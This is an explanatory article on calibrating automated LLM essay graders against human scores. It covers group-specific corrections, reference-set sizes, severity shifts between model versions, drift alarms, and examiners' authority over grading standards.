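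Correction isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same human effort to judge a sample of the new answers directly. Correction would give a more precise estimate if the grader were accurate enough, but none of the graders they tested on the Chatbot Arena benchmark was, though stronger ones came closer.

The same method works with more than two grades. For work that deserves each grade, the school calculates the share that receives every possible grade, then puts these shares in a matrix and inverts it. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging the results.

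### Separate corrections for different groups

Applying one correction to all work assumes that the grader's error is the same for every kind of work, and the British marking study suggests that it may not be. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' combined marks were 6.0 points too low on research and laboratory reports but only 1.4 points too low on coursework essays. A single shift would leave marks for the reports too low and push marks for the essays too high.

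A school can test for such differences before correcting them. Dubois and colleagues include an interaction term in their statistical model, which measures how much the gap between the grader's scores and people's scores changes from one group to another. They use it to check whether a grader favours answers from its own model family, and they add answer length to check whether it favours long answers. If the interaction is close to zero, one correction for everyone is enough.

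Estimating a separate shift for each group of essays risks overfitting. Suppose the errors on single essays have a standard deviation of 9 points. With 100 human-scored essays, a single shift applied to all scores has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the school divides the same essays into ten groups of ten, each group's shift has a standard error of 2.8 points. When the true differences between groups are smaller than that, separate shifts usually add more error than they remove.

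A compromise is to apply only part of each group's apparent difference from the common shift. Write d for the standard deviation of the true differences between groups, e for that of the errors on single essays and n for the number of essays in the group. The share to apply is

d² ÷ (d² + e²/n)

With d = 2, e = 9 and n = 10, this share is about a third. If the grader appears 6 points harsher than usual on one group, that group's essays get 2 extra points. The share grows as the school scores more essays from the group.

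Prompts can overfit in the same way. Corsi and colleagues considered choosing the best of their 27 prompts separately for each university, but had only 27 to 87 assignments per university on which to compare them. A prompt's rank at one university poorly predicted its rank at another, and some rankings were nearly reversed. The researchers suspected that separate choices would mostly fit noise, so they chose one prompt per model for all three universities.

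Groups can also overlap, since an answer may be both long and written by the grader's own model family. Multicalibration handles many overlapping groups. It applies to graders that output a probability that one answer is better than another, and it requires those probabilities to be right on average within every group and at every level of confidence.

For example, suppose a grader gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better in many pairs, and people prefer it in 70% of them. The grader is calibrated on average, but it favours long answers if people prefer the first answer in 60% of the pairs where it is longer and 80% where it is shorter. Multicalibration would lower the stated chance in the first group and raise it in the second.

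*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested this on five collections of answer pairs, measuring errors linked to an answer's position, length and model family. The program was not given these groups and looked for patterns of error in a numerical representation of each pair's text. Calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The grader also picked the answer people preferred more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average, because some corrected chances crossed 50% and changed the verdict.

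The results were weaker on small collections. After correction, the position error was 2.8% on the largest collection (73,900 pairs) but 13.4% on the smallest (709 pairs). On another small collection, two simpler methods designed for position errors did better than the program until the researchers gave it the position groups directly. Doing so lowered the remaining errors on every collection, so a school that already suspects a particular bias should include it in the correction.

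The experiments covered only comparisons between two answers, so they don't show how well multicalibration would correct essay scores. Rare groups are also a problem, because a few examples can't reliably show what the grader gets wrong. If only six students in a course write laboratory reports, it would be safer for a person to mark their reports than to fit a correction to them.

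## How many human-scored examples a correction needs, and when to refit it

A correction learns about weak essays only from the weak essays in its reference set. The grader described earlier matches the human marker's scores from 7 upwards and gives every worse essay a 7. It makes no errors on a reference set of essays that all deserve at least a 7, so a formula fitted to that set would not change its scores.

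### Enough weak essays

A random sample usually contains few weak essays. If 5% of the essays in a course are weak, a random sample of 100 will include about five. Suppose the grader overrates those five by an average of 1.5 points out of 10, and its errors on weak essays have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the average is 0.67 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 points. That range is too wide to justify any particular deduction. With 30 weak essays, the standard error falls to 0.27 points.

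To find enough weak essays, someone can skim a larger pile and set aside those that look poor. Markers who don't know about the skim should then score them, because some will be better than they looked. Picking the essays the grader scored lowest would miss the weak ones it overrates. Deliberately weak essays written by a language model are also a poor substitute, because the RAND study found that graders score such essays more accurately than real ones.

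A set with extra weak essays no longer has the same mix as the course. Morandi warns that taking too many examples from one end of the grader's scores biases the slope of a fitted line, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends random samples that cover the full range of difficulty. Weighting solves most of this problem. Suppose 50 of a course's 1,000 essays are weak, and the grader overrates them by 4 points and the rest by 1. Its average error is 1.15 points. In a reference set of 30 weak essays and 70 others, the unweighted average is 1.9, and subtracting that would lower every score by 0.75 points too much. Weighting each weak essay by 50/30 and each other essay by 950/70 brings the average back to 1.15.

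The grader's scores also have to vary, or nobody can estimate a slope. The standard error of the slope is roughly the scatter around the line divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the grader's scores. With 24 essays and a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.15 if the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.61 if their standard deviation is 0.5. Zhang and Yang (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* when they tried to convert an older model's scores into its successor's. The older model's scores for the 24 reference items spanned only two points. The fitted slope was 2.5, and the conversion moved the two models' average scores further apart on other work.

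### Independent markers and separate test essays

The markers should work without seeing each other's scores. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the research and law on grading legal answers, notes that second markers agree more with a first mark they have seen. Independent markers can disagree a lot. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in 1968 without a scoring guide, one professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. If one marker's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k markers is

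k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.58, two markers reach 0.73 and three reach 0.81.

A school that can pay for 200 marks will estimate a constant shift more precisely from 200 essays marked once than from 100 marked twice, because each new essay also averages out some of the automated grader's noise. The school should share the essays among several markers, though, or one marker's severity will become part of the correction.

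Checking for compression requires two human scores per essay, as explained earlier. On essays from Brazil's national exam, which had only one human score each, the automated graders in Sunkavalli's audit seemed to overrate the weakest fifth by 62 points out of 1,000 and underrate the strongest fifth by 216. When Sunkavalli ran the two-score check on four English essay tasks, compression remained on two, was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long narratives. A school therefore can't assume that its grader compresses scores just because others do.

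The school should test the correction on essays it didn't use for fitting. If it wants to use the correction on future exams, Nagl advises splitting the data by exam question instead of by essay. With four questions, it could fit on three and test on the fourth. A random split would put essays on every question in both groups, so the test couldn't show whether the correction works on a new question.

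### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, shows how much graders can differ in severity. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the Brazilian exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The model calls cost about $460 in total. The table shows results for six of the twelve models on the Portuguese essays.

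| Grader | Average difference from human score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest grader were 219 points apart on the same essays, but their scores correlated almost equally well with human scores. All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from practice websites that don't say who marked the essays, so the zero point for measuring leniency is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the gap between the two graders.

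Llama 3.3 was the only grader that scored the Portuguese essays too high. It scored the English essays too low, by an average of 19% of the scale, so a deduction fitted to its Portuguese scores would make its English scores worse. The other graders also scored the English essays too low, by varying amounts. On each English task, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven graders with just two people exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers'.

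### Ten, thirty or a hundred scored essays

Sunkavalli then tested corrections on 400 essays not used to fit them, repeating this with 200 random splits. These tests weren't part of the original plan. Without correction, the graders' typical error was 191 points. A constant shift reduced it to 167 when fitted to 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100.

Simple arithmetic explains why the gains shrink so fast. If the errors left after a perfect shift have a standard deviation of σ, a shift estimated from n essays gives a typical error of

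σ × √(1 + 1/n)

With σ = 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the observed figures. Using more essays improves the estimate of the shift but cannot bring the error below about 159, because the remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays.

With 100 essays, quantile mapping overfitted, and a straight line did slightly better than the shift, though the difference could be due to chance. On five-point scales, Subasic and colleagues found that corrections fitted step by step typically had errors about 9% above their lowest error after 100 examples and 5–6% above it after 200. For corrections fitted all at once, ten times as much data cut the error by only 4.3%.

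Morandi found that a straight-line correction improves little after 30 to 50 examples. A small neural network, which can fit a curve, was about as accurate as the line with 100 examples. With 1,500, it was more accurate, with an average error of 0.320 on a five-point scale compared with the line's 0.359. The network's advantage may be smaller in practice, because Morandi used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones and created the grader's bias artificially, using a curve that no line could fit. In Morandi's method, a fitted slope that is probably below about 0.3 is a sign that the grader's scores barely track human ones and that the prompt needs work before any correction.

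For most schools, 10 essays would reveal a large offset, and 50 to 100 would be enough to fit a line. A curve probably needs many more. These totals are for ordinary work and don't include the extra weak essays.

Even a well-fitted shift can leave many wrong decisions at the pass mark. Nova Lite scored 148 points too low on the Portuguese essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were false fails (the human score passed them but Nova Lite's failed them), and 1% were false passes. A shift fitted to 100 essays cut false fails to 10% but raised false passes to 16%, so total mistakes fell from 57% to 26% of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders should decide passes without human help, even after correction.

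### When a new version gets the old deduction

Suppose a school finds that its grader gives 2 points too many, so the school subtracts 2 from every score. The provider then replaces the model with a stricter version whose scores are accurate, but the school's program keeps subtracting 2 points.

| Deserved score | Old version | Old version minus 2 | New version | New version minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
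| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The new version has already removed the 2 points, so every essay is penalised twice. With a pass mark of 5, the middle essay now fails.

A correction fitted to one model can make a newer model's scores less accurate. Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays 30 points too high, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 40 points too low, so carrying over a 30-point deduction would leave Maverick's scores 70 points too low. Sunkavalli compared five such pairs of models, and severity changed in all of them.

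| Version change | Average change in score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates shifted scores in opposite directions, so nobody could have predicted the second shift from the first. Changing the prompt can also make a correction wrong. If someone tells the grader to be stricter after the school has fitted a deduction, students lose points for both.

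The school should keep the raw scores and store each correction with its model version, prompt and rubric, so that the program can block its use with any others. To refit the correction for a new version, the school has that version score the same reference essays and fits the formula again, which requires no new human marks. In Sunkavalli's simulation, a class graded by Sonnet 4.5 and then regraded by Sonnet 4.6 seemed to lose 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, though its work hadn't changed. Fitting a separate correction for each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of cases the error was at most about 13 points.

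### Checking a new version

Providers don't always announce changes, so the school should regularly rescore the same few essays and compare the results with the earlier scores. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's version of this check had at least an 86% chance of catching each of four of the five changes, with false alarms about 5% of the time. It needed about 100 essays to reliably detect the fifth, a 19-point change. The differences between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. With 20 essays, the standard error is at least 10 points, so a 19-point change is hard to tell from chance.

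A check for changes in a grader should cover more than its average score. In an October 2026 study, Zhang and Yang gave successive versions of three open models the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 at every level of quality. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. On average the two versions differed by only 0.11, so a check of the average could easily have missed the change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one.

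Zhang and Yang propose asking three questions about the new version, in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can it still separate good work from bad? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Does it rank the work differently? | The two versions agree on the order less than either agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore the old work, or keep the old version |
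| Has only the level moved? | More than 10% of the work changes sides at the cut-off | Refit the correction |

The check takes about 200 calls and at least 24 reference items spread across levels of quality. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the thresholds are a starting point. When they later applied them to GPT-5.4 and its stricter successor, GPT-5.5, the result was a recommendation to refit. The two versions had disagreed at the cut-off on 33% of the larger pool of proposals, and a correction fitted to the reference items reduced this to 19%.

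### A changed grader or changed work

If the class average falls from 6.4 last term to 5.4 this term, the students' work or the grader may have changed. Rescoring the reference essays helps to separate the two, because those essays stay the same. If their average falls from 5.8 to 4.9, and we assume the grader changed by the same amount on both sets, then about 0.9 points of the fall in the class average comes from the grader and 0.1 from the students' work.

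*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) turns this idea into a continuous check for companies that use a grader to monitor an AI product. The method has two alarms, the first of which detects a fall in the product's scores. The second tracks the gap between the grader's scores and human scores on a fixed reference set, which the current grader rescores one item at a time between its ordinary grading tasks.

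The reference alarm works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. With scores from 0 to 1, the program converts each gap to

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

It compares g with q, the average of g before monitoring began. To test whether the grader has become harsher, it starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after every rescored item by

1 + λ·(q − g)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Li keeps two totals for each criterion, one to detect harsher scoring and one to detect more lenient scoring. Five criteria need ten totals, so the overall risk of a false alarm at 100 is at most 10%.

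Suppose the grader becomes harsher by 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. Then q − g averages 0.1, and with λ = 1 the total grows by about 10% per rescored item, passing 100 after 49 of them. If the program rescores one reference item for every five ordinary ones, the alarm sounds after about 245 ordinary items.

A harsher grader also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound first. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the grader if the reference alarm sounds before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it, and to the product otherwise. When both the grader and the product have changed, the rule attributes the change to the grader, and the product alarm should not be trusted until the scores have been corrected for the new grader.

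Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, using 200 reference items and a wait of 300 items. When a stricter prompt made the grader harsher, the rule attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. A switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to detect. The alarm detected it in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 reference items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each.

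A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on the latest results after every new score. This gave a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for a false positive. Li's reference alarm gave one in 3% of those runs.

The method treats the old human scores as correct. If a school changes what it expects of students, those scores go out of date, and an accurate grader that follows the new expectations will set off the alarm. Markers then have to score the reference essays again.

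### Who may change the standard

Nagl distinguishes between applying a standard better and changing it. Better prompts, examples and checks on quotations help a grader apply the examiner's criteria. Fitting the weights of the criteria, or the table that converts points to grades, to human scores changes the standard, and Nagl argues that the examiner must review and adopt any such change.

RULERS, the method with the locked checklist, shows why. Its last stage fits a formula that includes essay length, so two essays with the same checklist results can get different scores because one is longer. A teacher may never have agreed to that, and a student couldn't find the reason in the rubric, because no criterion mentions length.

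A plain deduction is harder to classify, because subtracting 2 points from every score has the same effect on who passes as raising the pass mark by 2. If independent markers using the same rubric have shown that the grader scores 2 points too high, the deduction restores the existing standard. If the school subtracts 2 points because too many students passed, it has set a new standard, which the human scores in the reference set don't support. In both cases the examiner should approve the deduction, since a student can't trace it to anything in the essay.

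German examination law, Nagl's main example, makes this the examiner's job. Examiners set their own standards for a task but must apply them equally to every candidate's answer. They may consider average results when deciding what earns a pass, but once they set the conversion from points to grades, it applies to everyone. The examiner must also read and judge each answer personally, so a model can only propose a grade. Nagl advises examiners to form a view before looking at the proposal.

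If an examiner finds a fault in the rubric during grading, Nagl recommends saving the corrected rubric as a new version and regrading every answer on the changed criteria. The record should include the grader's original proposal and the reason for each later change: a misapplied criterion, a new rubric, or a decision about one student.
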